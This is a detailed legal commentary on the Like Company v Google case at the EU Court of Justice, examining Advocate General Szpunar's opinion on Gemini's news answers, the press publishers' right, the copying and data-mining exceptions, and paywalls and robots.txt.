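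In June 2026, however, Google accepted the need for a "new value exchange" with publishers and was exploring new kinds of AI partnerships (Brooker, 2026). Google could accept this need without conceding that its answers have reduced publishers' readership by any particular amount, but accepting it is harder to reconcile with the view that nothing important has changed.

### How publishers received the opinion

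The European Publishers Council responded on the day of the opinion under the headline "AI Cannot Build its News Services at Journalism's Expense". It welcomed "important elements" of Szpunar's reasoning but questioned whether part of his interpretation would affect publishers' ability to control and license AI services' use of their journalism.

Publishers have good reason to welcome the Advocate General's view that Article 15 applies to chatbots that retrieve news articles, and that leaving a page open is not consent. His test for copying also gives some weight to their concern about substitution, since the result depends on whether the user can do without the original.

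But substitution counts only if the answer also reuses the article's form of expression. Szpunar rejects the broadest version of the publishers' argument when he says that copyright does not protect against competition as such (point 130). Publishers can reply that an answer made only of facts may damage their investment as much as one that borrows the article's phrases. This is a reasonable criticism of the law, but the argument is difficult to win in court because recital 57 excludes mere facts from protection.

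The limit also affects what publishers can sell, because an AI company has little reason to buy a licence for something it can lawfully do for free. If it can report the facts from any open page, a publisher can charge only for access to articles behind a barrier or for permission to stay close to an article's wording. A site like balatonkornyeke.hu, which needs open pages to attract readers for its advertisers, would have little to sell. This may be what the council had in mind when it mentioned control and licensing.

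Szpunar believes his interpretation leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles (point 235). Publishers had argued the opposite in May 2026, when the Court ruled on Italy's system of fair compensation. Christian Van Thillo, chairman of the European Publishers Council, said that publishers are no match for dominant platforms in negotiations unless they have transparency, the relevant data and protection against coercion.

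That judgment gave publishers some of what they wanted. According to the European Magazine Media Association's *European Press Publishers Welcome Landmark EU Court Judgment on Fair Remuneration*, member states may require online services to negotiate, to pay fair remuneration and to supply the data needed to calculate it. Services also must not reduce the visibility of a publisher's content during the negotiations. But these safeguards help a publisher negotiate the price of a use only if it can show that its right covers that use.

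This could be difficult to prove with a chatbot, because usually only the user and the provider see its answers. It would be especially difficult where the publisher must show that the copying is systematic. News Media Europe had already asked the Commission for a rebuttable presumption of use, which would also apply to retrieval. If there were plausible signs that an AI company had used an article, the company would have to prove that it had not. This would help establish that Gemini had fetched an article, but the publisher would still have to show that the answer copied the article's form of expression.

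Publishers are therefore also seeking help from politicians. Seven publisher groups asked the EU and Canada to include a pledge to protect news from AI search summaries in the declaration from their summit in Montreal on 29 and 30 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*).

Members of the European Parliament have gone further and want full compensation for news outlets that lose traffic and revenue to AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*. Such compensation could cover an answer that contains only facts, because it would depend on whether readers were diverted, not on whether text was copied. Article 15, as Szpunar reads it, does not provide this, so publishers would probably need new legislation.

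## Google's defence of Gemini's answers

Google denies that Gemini's answer about the dolphins copied Like Company's article or made it available to the public. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the request for a preliminary ruling, Google also argues that if the answer did display text from the article, the extract was too short for the press publishers' right to cover it. If the extract was long enough, Google says, the EU exceptions for temporary copying and for text and data mining would permit it anyway. Google adds that Hungarian law does not apply because it did not train the chatbot in Hungary or on Hungarian hardware.

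### A model without a library

Google's main argument is about how Gemini works. It told the Hungarian court that Gemini is a creative tool that people use to find ideas, look for simple explanations and get more done. Gemini converts text into tokens and has no fixed database from which it could fetch an article on request. According to William Fry's summary, Google therefore argues that any similarity to Like Company's articles is incidental or the result of hallucination.

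Google's argument about training is serious, because one local news story has very little influence on a model that has learned from an enormous amount of text. According to *First AI case on copyright*, Google's lawyer said at the hearing that the chance of a word-for-word quotation is minute, partly because the original is only one of many training sources. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) conclude that training is not in itself reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns instead of fixing protected expression. They add that more evidence about the technical steps would be valuable.

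The rapporteur, Spineanu-Matei, asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged a risk of "textual memorization", regardless of the chatbot's purpose. Google's lawyer Albrecht Conrad conceded the risk but replied that nothing in the Hungarian case showed Gemini copying any particular article, according to Courthouse News. This is a good answer in a lawsuit about past infringement, because a risk of copying does not prove that Gemini copied Like Company's articles.

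The point about tokens is weaker. Software represents each token as a number but can convert the sequence back into the original text. Computers store all text as numbers, so an article in tokens is still a copy. Google's argument works better for the trained model, from which nobody can normally recover a given article.

Grounding is a bigger problem for Google. In its pleadings, Google says that Gemini has no database of its own, but also that it collects data through the Google Search database. Even a model that has memorised nothing can copy from a page that the software has just placed in its prompt. The page is then one of only a few sources, so close similarity is much more likely and harder to call a coincidence.

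Google also told the Hungarian court that Gemini can display a modified version of an article if the user has supplied the original. The user who asked about the dolphins supplied only a website and a subject. Anything else in the answer must have come from a retrieved page or the model's training, or been made up.

### What the invented details prove

The hallucination defence relies on Like Company having no exclusive right over facts or over details that Gemini invented. If every part of the answer is a fact or an invention, it contains none of the article's form of expression and does not infringe.

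Gemini certainly did not copy the invented details, such as the 25-metre pool, from the article, which mentions no pool. Although these details make up most of the answer, a court still has to consider what the answer took from the article, because the reproduction right covers copying in part. If a chatbot copied 200 words from the 579-word dolphin article and added 600 invented words, its answer would contain about a third of the article even though three quarters of the answer was invented.

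Google's defence therefore depends on the rest of Gemini's answer. To test it, the Hungarian court would have to set aside the invented details about the pool and the critics and compare the remaining sentences with the article. Google is right if those sentences share only names and events with the article. If they also follow the article's phrasing and the way it tells the story, the inventions do not help Google.

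The invented details also do not show whether Gemini retrieved the article. It may have fetched all or part of the page and added false details, or it may have fetched nothing and based its answer on the prompt, which already mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake. A correct detail that was in the article but not in the prompt, such as the singer's 20-year dream, would be evidence that the answer was not based on the prompt alone. Google's records of the search, if it kept them, would be better evidence.

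If Gemini fetched the page, as Szpunar presumes, its software probably made at least a temporary copy before the model generated its answer. Hallucination is no defence to that copying, because the copy exists whatever the answer contains. Google would have to rely on one of the exceptions, or on Szpunar's view that a chatbot may generally read a page that no technical barrier protects.

The hallucination defence also gets weaker as chatbots improve. Google described generative AI to the Hungarian court as an experimental technology that can make things up, but grounding is meant to make answers more accurate. If a summary is accurate, Google would have to argue instead that Gemini took only facts. This is the better argument because it does not require Gemini to have been wrong.

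### Facts, readers and European AI

At the hearing, Google argued that the law protects texts and not the information in them. *First AI case on copyright*, which is sympathetic to publishers, accepts this. In its pleadings, Google presents Article 15 as a balance between publishers' investment and the public's freedom of expression and information, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. Readers benefit from this freedom when a chatbot briefly explains a long report or summarises a story in a language they cannot read.

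Google adds that having to consider publishers' investment for every extract would conflict with the principle that a provider need not check the pages to which its search results lead. This argument is more convincing for a search engine, whose results lead to pages that others wrote, than for Gemini, which writes the answer itself.

Readers also need someone to report the news. Like Company's lawyer argued at the hearing that chatbots will have no content to show if publishers go bankrupt. Google's public-interest argument is therefore strongest if summaries leave publishers able to pay for reporting.

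Technology companies also argue that a ruling against Google could harm the European economy. Just before the hearing, Project DISCO, a policy blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), to which Google belongs, warned that Europe could lose a €1.2 trillion opportunity if the Court restricted data mining. It noted that hospitals, lawyers and journalists use data mining too, and that the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel have rules that favour AI developers.

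The €1.2 trillion figure exaggerates what is at stake. It is the lower end of the blog's estimate of everything generative AI could add to Europe's GDP within a decade, and a stricter rule on data mining would not eliminate all of that. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation*, a study commissioned by Google and CCIA Europe, estimates a smaller loss, with restrictions reducing the annual potential from €1,650 billion to as little as €1,050 billion, or by a little over a third. This estimate assumes widespread adoption of AI and concerns data mining in general, so it does not show what Europe would lose if chatbots had to avoid copying the wording of news articles.

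Project DISCO argues more persuasively that a few large companies might negotiate licences with major publishers, but European startups could not afford them. Google is one of the large companies, so a licensing requirement might protect it from new competitors. Szpunar agrees that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs (point 137), but he notes that a tariff may be preferable where such costs are high (point 151), according to Schrepel. Under a tariff, a startup could pay a standard price without negotiating with each publisher.

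### The Commission and governments at the hearing

Most of the six member states that took part in the March 2026 hearing supported Like Company rather than Google, according to *First AI case on copyright*. The law firm Bird & Bird described the positions of the states, the Commission and the parties as sharply diverging, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Europe's Top Court Holds First-Ever Generative AI Copyright Hearing* (2026). Both descriptions can be right, since governments can support the same side for different reasons.

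The Commission helped Google by objecting to most of the questions, but the views it gave in case the Court answered them mostly favoured the publisher. In its view, it does not matter that Gemini represents text as tokens and vectors (lists of numbers that capture how words are used), partly because small companies cannot be expected to understand and challenge such technical arguments. That difficulty is a reason to make AI providers explain their systems, but it does not show that the systems copy. The wording of the reproduction right, which covers copying "in any form", is a stronger argument for the Commission's view.

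The Commission was closer to Google on training. Courthouse News reports that its lawyers urged the judges to distinguish training from output and said that detecting patterns across large datasets is not in itself reproduction. They added that the legal assessment depends on how the system operates in practice. This is compatible with their dismissal of the token argument, because a developer may be free to look for patterns in articles and still have copied the articles to do so.

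Outside court, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has insisted that AI training is covered by the text and data mining exception, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Project DISCO reports that most member states consider new legislation unnecessary for now. A government could hold that view and still support Like Company if it thinks existing law protects publishers against chatbots.

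One argument at the hearing was that Google should have to prove that Gemini does not reproduce articles, because Google knows how its systems work. This would undermine Conrad's reply that there was no evidence of copying. Participants also discussed whether EU law applies if a developer trains its model on a server in the United States. The general view seemed to be that the Court should consider the process as a whole, and that a chatbot that answers in Hungarian is aimed at a European audience.

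### Which of Google's arguments Szpunar accepted

The Advocate General sided with Google on the freedom to report facts, the lack of evidence of training on Like Company's articles, the TDM exception and the dolphin answer. He rejected other arguments that would have protected Google more broadly:

- Training does involve reproduction, which is why developers need the exception.
- New wording does not by itself put an answer beyond the publisher's right, as Rijo reports.
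- The "new public" argument does not rule out infringement when a chatbot makes available an article that was already free to read.
- A publisher that leaves its articles open has not implicitly consented to their reuse by chatbots.
- Article 15 can apply to answers that Gemini gives in the EU, wherever Google trained the model.

Szpunar didn't completely agree with either side about the copies that Gemini's software may make while it retrieves a page. He thinks the law allows some of them without the publisher's permission, while others can require it, depending on the circumstances.

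### Google's response to the opinion

Google's public response in November 2026 focused on training. According to Kitson, a spokesperson called the text and data mining exceptions "vital for Europe's competitiveness and AI development" and acknowledged Advocate General Szpunar's view that EU law permits training on publicly available information. That wording omits the condition that the rightholder has not reserved the use. The Court may also leave the training question undecided, as Szpunar advises.

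Google's spokesperson defended Gemini's answers by saying that the chatbot learns linguistic patterns and creates original outputs. This describes how the model learned to write, but not what happens when Gemini fetches an article and writes an answer from it, which is the use that Szpunar thinks can infringe.

Google also relied on the controls it offers publishers. But according to Schrepel, Szpunar notes that blocking Google's bots may affect how a website appears in search results (point 227). A publisher may therefore leave its pages open simply because it wants readers to find them.

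## Copyright scholars' warnings about the case

Some legal academics expected this case to settle whether developers may train AI models on protected works in the EU. In July 2025, a contributor to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, wrote that the Court would have to resolve the issue and that its answer would determine the future of advanced AI training in the EU. Other scholars thought the case was a poor basis for such a ruling, partly because the Hungarian court's questions left unclear what Gemini had done with Like Company's articles.

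### The European Copyright Society's comment

In a comment published on 3 March 2026, a week before the hearing, the European Copyright Society urged the Court, sitting as a Grand Chamber, to be cautious. The Society takes no money or instructions from any stakeholder, and its opinions represent the views of a majority of its members.

The European Copyright Society considers Like Company's complaint plausible but objects to the way the Hungarian court presented it. The Society calls the court's reference "factually murky" because it confuses chatbots, large language models and search engines. In Gemini's case, the search engine finds an article, the language model writes the answer, and the chatbot is the product that combines the two for the user. A court that confuses them may attribute to the model a copy that the search software made, or assume that a model stores articles as a search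 index does.

Accounts of the basic facts differ. Bonadio, Guadamuz and four other scholars say in a Google-funded study that Like Company typed the dolphin prompt to test Gemini, and that the answer accurately restated the article's key information. Google told the Hungarian court that Gemini had invented most of the answer. An answer can contain both accurate facts and inventions, but judges deciding what counts as copying need to know how much of each there was. If Like Company typed the prompt, it lost no readers to this particular answer, which is only evidence of what Gemini might have told other people.

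The Society's second criticism is that the Hungarian court did not consistently identify the right at stake. Like Company relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15, but the court's questions also refer to the general rights in the InfoSoc Directive. The court asked whether the general right of communication to the public "may exclude" Article 15. Article 15 leaves very short extracts free to use, a limit that EU lawmakers debated heavily. Bonadio and Guadamuz warn that a publisher could get round this limit if it could challenge the same use under the general rights instead.

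Szpunar follows the Society on most of these points. He describes the Gemini chatbot and the Gemini models separately, and he assesses the chatbot's answers under the press publishers' right. He takes questions 1 and 4 together, as the Society proposed, but applies a different test to each right.

Szpunar could not resolve the uncertainty about the facts. He presumes that Gemini retrieved Like Company's articles, and writes that retrieval "may involve" making technical copies of them. His advice is therefore conditional, which suits a procedure in which the national court establishes the facts. But if the judges adopt it, they will make rules for the whole EU based on assumptions about Gemini that the Hungarian court has yet to check. The Society's call for caution still applies to the judgment, especially to any general statement about how chatbots work.

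### Questions the dispute may not need

Bonadio and Guadamuz argue that training should be left out of the case because the model behind the dolphin answer cannot have trained on Like Company's article. They say the model was Gemini 1.0, whose training text ended in February 2023, and Like Company published the article in July 2023. They warn that confusing retrieval with training could lead the Court to rule on matters it need not decide to resolve the dispute.

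Their argument about dates is convincing for the dolphin article if they have the right version of Gemini. However, the date of the answer is unknown, and a later version might have been trained on more recent text. Like Company's claim also covers other articles, some of which may have appeared before February 2023. Throughout the period of the claim, Article 15 would have protected anything the company published in 2022. The dates therefore remove the only known example of training on Like Company's articles, but they do not rule out training on others.

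The Society and the Google-funded scholars largely agree on this procedural point. Google's funding is a reason to treat the study's conclusions on infringement with caution, but an independent group of scholars also criticised the Hungarian court for confusing training with the chatbot's answers.

Szpunar heeded this warning and advised the Court to reject both training questions. If the judges agree, the case will not decide the future of AI training in the EU, as the Verfassungsblog post had predicted.

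But Szpunar then answers the questions anyway, explaining that he wants to assist the Court. He considers whether training involves copying, whether the TDM exception covers it and whether EU law applies to training abroad. His analysis covers "protected works and other subject matter" in general, so it extends to authors' copyright, which Like Company does not claim. Bonadio and Guadamuz also analysed training at length, in case the Court considered it necessary.

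Even if the judges say nothing about training, lawyers can cite Szpunar's view in other cases, which reduces the practical effect of his caution. Google has already cited his view in its public response to the opinion.

### Why Guadamuz keeps training and answers apart

Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex has written about AI and data mining since 2012 and co-wrote the Google-funded study. In March 2026, shortly after the hearing, he criticised a series of questions from Szpunar in a commentary that IE-Forum republished.

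Szpunar had asked Google which country's law should apply, referring to the Rome II Regulation, which sets the EU's rules for deciding this in disputes such as infringement claims. Google replied that Hungarian law applied because Like Company was seeking protection in Hungary, but that it could not apply to training in another country. A court would have to examine each act separately. Hungarian law might therefore apply to an answer from Gemini but not to the training of its model.

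Szpunar then suggested that a court might have to look at the whole chain of actions to decide where the damage occurred. He cited *Acacia*, an earlier case about designs, and gave the example of a book copied without permission in one country and distributed in another. Google's lawyers objected that copyright consists of separate rights, so copying a book and distributing the copy are separate acts. They cited *Austro-Mechana*, a case about cloud storage in which the Court had analysed such acts separately. Szpunar answered that *Austro-Mechana* concerned private copying and was not comparable.

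Guadamuz agrees with Google. He thinks the book is a poor comparison because the same copies cross the border, whereas training produces something entirely different, a model that "does not contain any copies as such". Though wary of comparing machines with people, he offers a comparison he considers closer, in which someone copies a text in one country and a person reads the copy there, then recites or summarises it in another country. The recital may infringe, but a court has to examine the recital to decide whether it does.

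Guadamuz argues that if courts treated training and answers as one act, they could find that an answer copies an article merely because the developer copied the article during training, even if the answer contains none of the article's wording. A developer could then face claims over almost anything its model produced. He also points out that training may be lawful in the country where it takes place, for example as fair use in the United States, even if the same act would infringe elsewhere. And a grounded answer may come from a page that was not in the model's training data.

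In response to the territorial argument, Like Company says the place of training should not matter. According to Courthouse News, it warned that technology companies could otherwise sidestep European copyright. This is a serious problem because, if courts examine each act separately, a company may be able to train a model abroad under more permissive rules and then offer it to Europeans. But treating every answer as a continuation of the training is a poor solution, because it would also cover answers that contain only facts. A law that dealt directly with models trained abroad would be more precise.

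*Acacia* is also only limited support for a combined analysis. It concerned Community designs, which are single rights valid throughout the EU. The press publishers' right comes from an EU directive, but each member state grants it under its own law, so there is less reason to assign the whole chain of events to one place.

Guadamuz's claim that models contain no copies is the weakest part of his argument. In a joint study, he, Bonadio and others accept that models occasionally memorise and reproduce passages. This does not defeat the case for separate analysis, because a court can compare Gemini's answer with the article and find copying whether the words came from the model's training or from a page it had just retrieved. Bonadio and Guadamuz write that the proof of memorisation "lies solely in the output".

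In the opinion, Szpunar considers territoriality separately for training outside the EU and for the chatbot's answers, so his advice is not structured around the combined analysis that alarmed Guadamuz. He also treats the copy that the software may make during retrieval as a step separate from both training and answers.

### The fear of a licensing economy

The European Copyright Society also warned that a rash decision could move Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which multinationals from outside Europe offer AI systems as a service. It thinks society might then miss some of the benefits of AI, and the problems of creators' consent and the distribution of revenue would remain.

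If developers needed a licence for most uses of protected text, they would have to negotiate with a very large number of rightholders. Google could afford the lawyers and fees, but a European university or startup might be unable to, and would have to rent access to a large company's model instead of building its own. Publishers would receive money, but might license articles without asking the journalists who wrote them. Article 15 gives those journalists a share of the revenue but does not say how much.

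The Society's fear is reasonable, but a ruling for Google would not necessarily help European developers either. Google already offers Gemini in Europe without a licence from Like Company, and it has a search index that a startup would struggle to match. Free use of articles would lower costs for every developer but leave this advantage in place.

Bonadio and Guadamuz generally favour a narrow reading of publishers' rights but say that creators must receive adequate payment. They support proposals for collective management, in which one organisation licenses works for many rightholders, or for payments required by law. A startup could find a standard payment easier than thousands of negotiations, though the effect on competition would depend on the price. News Media Europe's objection to compulsory licences would still apply.

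Szpunar's advice would avoid much of what the Society feared, because much training and the reporting of facts would need no licence. But if most large publishers reserved their articles from data mining, developers would again have to negotiate licences for much of the best text. He offers less on consent and revenue for creators. The opinion has no separate part on what journalists should receive, and the Hungarian court did not ask about it.

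### Hoffmann's case for involving competition law

*Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright Law* (Hoffmann, 2025), a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, argued that the Hungarian court's questions could not resolve every problem AI poses for copyright. It said that EU law, especially the TDM exception, had struggled to keep up with the technology since 2019. It also raised broader concerns about human creativity and media plurality (the survival of a range of independent news sources).

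Hoffmann connects these concerns with competition law. A publisher may have a right under copyright law to refuse a use of its articles, but that right is little help if the publisher would lose too many readers by refusing a dominant company. Competition law can address whether the company is abusing its power over the publisher.

He says regulators and courts need to reassess the effect on media plurality from an antitrust perspective, and contrasts this case with *VG Media*, an earlier German dispute between publishers and Google over short extracts in search results. Readers could follow those extracts to the publisher's website, but a chatbot's answer can give them much less reason to visit it. An earlier finding about search extracts is therefore weak evidence that AI answers cause no competition problem.

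Hoffmann advised the Court to address the technical details in its reasoning, and he thought the case could encourage a new framework covering media freedom, technology and digital competition. The Society also wants the judges to understand retrieval and next-word prediction, but it is more worried about how far their ruling might reach. Its caution seems wiser for the judgment itself, because a detailed rule based on how Gemini worked in 2023 could soon be out of date, and judges cannot design a wider framework by answering four questions about copyright.

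Szpunar says little about how the case relates to competition law. According to Schrepel, he cites neither the EU's ban on abuse of a dominant position nor the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. He had a good procedural reason to leave them out, since the Hungarian court asked only about intellectual property. But he argues that his proposal is balanced because publishers supposedly have a strong bargaining position, and evidence from competition cases would have helped him test whether they do.

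### Disagreements about the opinion

Scholars disagreed on the main legal issues before Szpunar published his opinion. Dornis and Lucchi (2025) argued in *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* that training may involve reproduction and that AI-generated answers may be a communication to the public, especially when a company offers them through a public interface. Bonadio and Guadamuz concluded that training is not in itself reproduction and that short paraphrases do not communicate an article to a new public.

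Szpunar is closer to Dornis and Lucchi on whether these rights can apply, since he thinks training involves copying and chatbots can make articles available. But the result for developers is often closer to what Bonadio and Guadamuz wanted. He thinks the TDM exception generally permits the copying, and he would normally require a systematic pattern of recognisable reuse before finding that a chatbot makes an article available.

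Commentary since 3 November has differed on whether AI developers or Like Company should be more worried. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* presented the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. Rijo, writing on the day of the opinion, asked whether Like Company's claim would pass Szpunar's test. Both concerns are justified, because the proposed rules could make a chatbot provider liable, but Szpunar's closing guidance leans towards Google, partly because of the measures Google seems to have taken. The warning is therefore more urgent for companies that have done little to stop their chatbots from copying.

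Law360 also called the potentially unlawful answers "copyright-infringing", although Like Company relies only on the press publishers' right. The shorthand is understandable because the two rights are related, but it could make journalists and other authors think Szpunar has assessed a claim of theirs. The Society had criticised the Hungarian court for a similar lack of clarity.

In *Beyond AI News Summaries*, Fernández Carballo (2026) called the opinion a significant development in applying EU copyright law to generative AI. That is true of the opinion as a whole, but the judgment may be much narrower if the judges reject the training questions.

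## Whether retrieving an article needs the publisher's permission

Google and Like Company first disagree about the copies that Google's software makes before Gemini shows the user anything. Google denies that Gemini stores or retrieves copies of articles. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that Google relies, as a fallback, on the exceptions for temporary copying and for text and data mining.

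Szpunar presumes that Gemini did retrieve Like Company's articles, so Google's fallback argument matters more than its denial. He thinks some of the copies need the publisher's permission and others do not, depending largely on how the chatbot reached the article.

### The copies behind a grounded answer

Systems differ in their details, but a chatbot that answers from the web can copy an article at several stages.

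| Copy | When the software makes it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | When a crawler visits the page, often long before anyone asks about it | Until the search engine updates or removes the entry |
| Cache | When the system fetches a page and keeps it in case it needs it again | Minutes to weeks |
| Prompt | When the software places text from the page next to the user's question | Until the answer is complete, or longer if the provider keeps a log |
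| Working memory | While the model processes the prompt | Seconds |

Gemini draws on the Google Search index, so it may not need to visit the publisher's website when a user asks a question. In that case, the important visit is the one the crawler made, perhaps weeks earlier.

Szpunar uses the term "technical reproductions" in the headings of his opinion for copies that the software may make "during the RAG process". The term fits the cached page, the text in the prompt and the data in working memory, but it fits the search index less well because Google builds the index for ordinary search whether or not anyone uses Gemini.

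The reproduction right covers temporary copies in any form, so it would cover such copies even if Google objected that they are mere by-products of the technology. Another Advocate General, Nicholas Emiliou, made a similar point in March 2026 in *Austro-Mechana* (C-579/24), a different case from the cloud storage judgment of the same name that Google's lawyers cited at the hearing. He advised that online sharing platforms reproduce their users' uploads when they store them, and that it is in principle irrelevant that these copies are "merely incidental" to showing the content to the public. Rosati (2026), in *AG Emiliou advises CJEU to rule that OCSSPs' authorization under Article 17*, called this a useful pointer for the debate about AI training. Emiliou limited his remarks to sharing platforms, but he was interpreting the same reproduction right that Article 15 gives to press publishers.

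Article 15 does not cover "very short extracts" of an article. If the search passed only a headline and a line of text to Gemini, that may count as such an extract, and Google would then need no exception for the prompt. It might still need one for a full copy elsewhere in the system.

### The temporary-copy exception

Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive permits some copying without the rightholder's consent, and the CDSM Directive extends it to the press publishers' right. It has five conditions, and a copy must meet all of them:

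1. The copy is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
4. Its sole purpose is to enable a lawful use of the work, or to let an intermediary transmit the work in a network between third parties.
5. It has no independent economic significance.

In 2009 the Court of Justice applied these conditions to Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company. Infopaq scanned newspapers, converted the scans to text, searched the text for its customers' keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The Court held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than necessary for the process and the software then deletes it automatically. The printed extracts failed this test because they lasted until someone threw them away.

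In a second ruling in the dispute, in 2012, the Court considered Infopaq's use of the process to help its staff write summaries of articles. Although the newspapers had not authorised the summaries, the Court treated writing them as a lawful use, because EU law did not restrict it and both parties accepted that Danish law did not either. This helps Google considerably, because if Article 15 leaves a chatbot free to report the facts in an article, a brief copy that enables such an answer also serves a lawful use.

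The text in the prompt is therefore the easiest copy for Google to defend, if its systems delete it promptly. The defence is less certain for a cached page. In a 2014 case involving the media monitoring service Meltwater, the Court accepted that people who read a web page do not infringe through the copies in their browser's cache. But a provider's cache might serve answers to thousands of users, rather than help one person view a page. The search index is the hardest copy to fit within the exception because Google keeps it. Rosati reports that Emiliou similarly considered Article 5(1) inapplicable to sharing platforms because the copies on their servers are not temporary.

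Publishers could also argue under the fifth condition that access to fresh articles makes Gemini more valuable. In the 2012 ruling, the Court said a temporary copy has independent economic significance if it produces a profit beyond the profit from the lawful use. Google could reply that the added value comes from the answers, which are the lawful use, and that nobody would pay for a copy that disappears a few seconds later. Google's reply seems right for the copy in the prompt, but it is weaker if the provider keeps the article and reuses it for other purposes.

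### Which exception Szpunar's advice fits

Google's other fallback, the TDM exception, might also cover retrieval, because the directive's definition of mining includes automated analysis "in order to generate information". A chatbot that reads an article to find out who wants dolphins in a lake arguably does that. But a chatbot that summarises an article passes on what it reports instead of discovering something by analysing it. Before the opinion, an article on IP Stars, a legal directory, listed three conditions for the exception: lawful access, no reservation by the rightholder, and copies made solely for mining. The article expressed doubt that the exception could cover the chatbot's final answer, even if it covered training.

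A publisher can switch off the TDM exception by reserving its rights, for example with a few lines in its website's robots.txt file, but Article 5(1) contains no such option. Every publisher could therefore require a licence for retrieval by reserving its rights if only the TDM exception applied to grounding, but not if Article 5(1) applied.

The Court's press release, CJEU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), mentions the TDM exception only for training and does not name the provision that allows some copying during retrieval without the publisher's permission. The result it describes fits Article 5(1) better than the TDM exception. If Szpunar had relied on the TDM exception alone for grounding, a publisher's reservation should have been a factor in whether the use infringes. The press release lists only two factors, unlawful access and an answer that recognisably reuses the form of expression.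 Either would prevent the copy from enabling a lawful use, which is the fourth condition of Article 5(1). This is an inference from the outcome, and a court could also apply the two exceptions together. A recital of the CDSM Directive confirms that Article 5(1) still applies to mining that needs only temporary copies.

Lawful access is important under either exception. Article 4 covers only "lawfully accessible" works, which include articles the publisher has put online for everyone. KIberblick reports that Szpunar, in the part of his opinion on training, reads this condition as ruling out manifestly illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and the circumvention of technical protection.

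The clearest precedent under Article 5(1) is *Filmspeler* (2017), which concerned a media player with links to websites that streamed films without permission. Streaming creates the same short-lived copies whether the source is legal or not, but the Court held that the exception did not protect viewers who deliberately streamed from illegal sources. Those films came from websites that had no right to show them, whereas an article behind a paywall comes from the publisher itself, though the chatbot may have accessed it unlawfully. Szpunar's rule is therefore a fairly small step beyond *Filmspeler*.

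### Paywalls, scraping blocks and the word "effective"

According to the CJEU's press release, a chatbot may not circumvent effective technical measures such as paywalls and blocks on scraping (automated extraction from web pages).

The reference to scraping matters for free websites because a publisher that depends on advertising, as Like Company does, can leave its pages open to people and still block bots. On Szpunar's approach, a chatbot that evaded such a block could infringe even though any person could read the article for free. To rely on this, Like Company would have to show that its sites had a block between June 2023 and May 2024 and that Google's software bypassed it.

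The press release does not define "effective". The natural source for a definition is Article 6 of the InfoSoc Directive, which requires member states to prohibit the circumvention of "effective technological measures". Under Article 6, a measure is effective if it lets the rightholder control the use of the work through an access control or a protection process, such as encryption, that achieves its objective. A measure can be effective even if someone is able to break it, because otherwise the prohibition would never apply to a measure that someone had broken.

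The Court relied on that definition in *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021), a case about embedding images from other websites. Szpunar was also the Advocate General in that case. The Court held that copyright holders can limit their consent to embedding only by using effective technological measures. It required this for legal certainty, because ordinary internet users might otherwise be unable to tell whether the copyright holder objected.

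Website barriers vary greatly in strength. A server that sends the article only to logged-in subscribers is plainly using an access control. Some paywalls are much weaker because the server sends everyone the full text and a script then hides it, so a bot that ignores the script still receives the article. Scraping blocks may refuse bots that identify themselves, require visitors to solve a puzzle, or check visitors' behaviour for signs of automation. A bot that pretends to be an ordinary browser to get past a block has circumvented it in any normal sense of the word, but it is harder to say that a bot has circumvented a paywall if it never ran the script hiding the text.

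Germany's Federal Court of Justice once used a lower threshold. In its 2010 *Session-ID* judgment, it held that a link that bypassed a website's technical barrier could infringe even if the barrier was not "effective" in the statutory sense, as long as the barrier made the rightholder's wishes recognisable. This test would suit publishers, since a professional bot operator can recognise an objection more easily than an ordinary user can. But Szpunar uses the word "effective", and the EU Court of Justice's reasoning in *VG Bild-Kunst* points to the stricter test.

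The index creates a further difficulty because many newspapers with paywalls let Google's crawler read the full article so that it appears in search results, while human visitors see only the opening lines. If Gemini takes the text from the index, nobody has circumvented the paywall, but the publisher may have agreed to the crawler's access only for search. The press release presents circumvention as the main example of unlawful access, not the only one, so a court could find this access unlawful too. It could equally decide that the access was lawful and that the dispute is about what Google did afterwards. A similar problem would arise if a chatbot company bought an ordinary subscription and had its software log in, in breach of the publisher's terms.

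Google has itself sued a data-scraping company, SerpApi, for allegedly bypassing technological safeguards to copy and resell Google's search results. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint for now, as reported in Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, ruling that Google had not plausibly alleged that its system operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose content appeared in the results. American law does not bind the Court of Justice, but Article 6 also protects measures against acts that the *rightholder* has not authorised. A publisher that blocks bots on its own website should easily meet this requirement, even if it pays a security company to run the block. It might have more trouble relying on a barrier that a social network put up for its own reasons.

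### Robots.txt as a barrier

A robots.txt file specifies which pages bots may fetch, but the server still delivers a page to a bot that ignores the file. As the press release describes it, the proposed ruling leaves open whether ignoring such an instruction counts as circumventing an effective technical measure.

The definition in Article 6 suggests that it does not. The file gives the publisher no control over access, because it works only if the bot follows it.

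Publishers can reasonably respond that robots.txt is addressed to machines and keeps many bots out in practice, because operators of well-behaved crawlers have followed such files for decades. Szpunar gives this some support at point 227, which Schrepel quotes, where he refers to robots.txt "or other measures designed to block those bots", as though the file were one such measure. But he was discussing implied consent, and a measure can be designed to block bots without being effective in the legal sense.

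The question will come up because some AI companies distinguish between crawling the web in bulk and fetching one page for one user. They treat a single fetch as the user's own visit and do not always apply robots.txt to it. If robots.txt does not count as a barrier, a publisher could have more control over training than over grounding, since KIberblick reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to opt out of training. It adds that the new shared robots.txt signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect covers only training. A publisher who wants to rely on the access rule would be wise to also use a block that actually prevents access.

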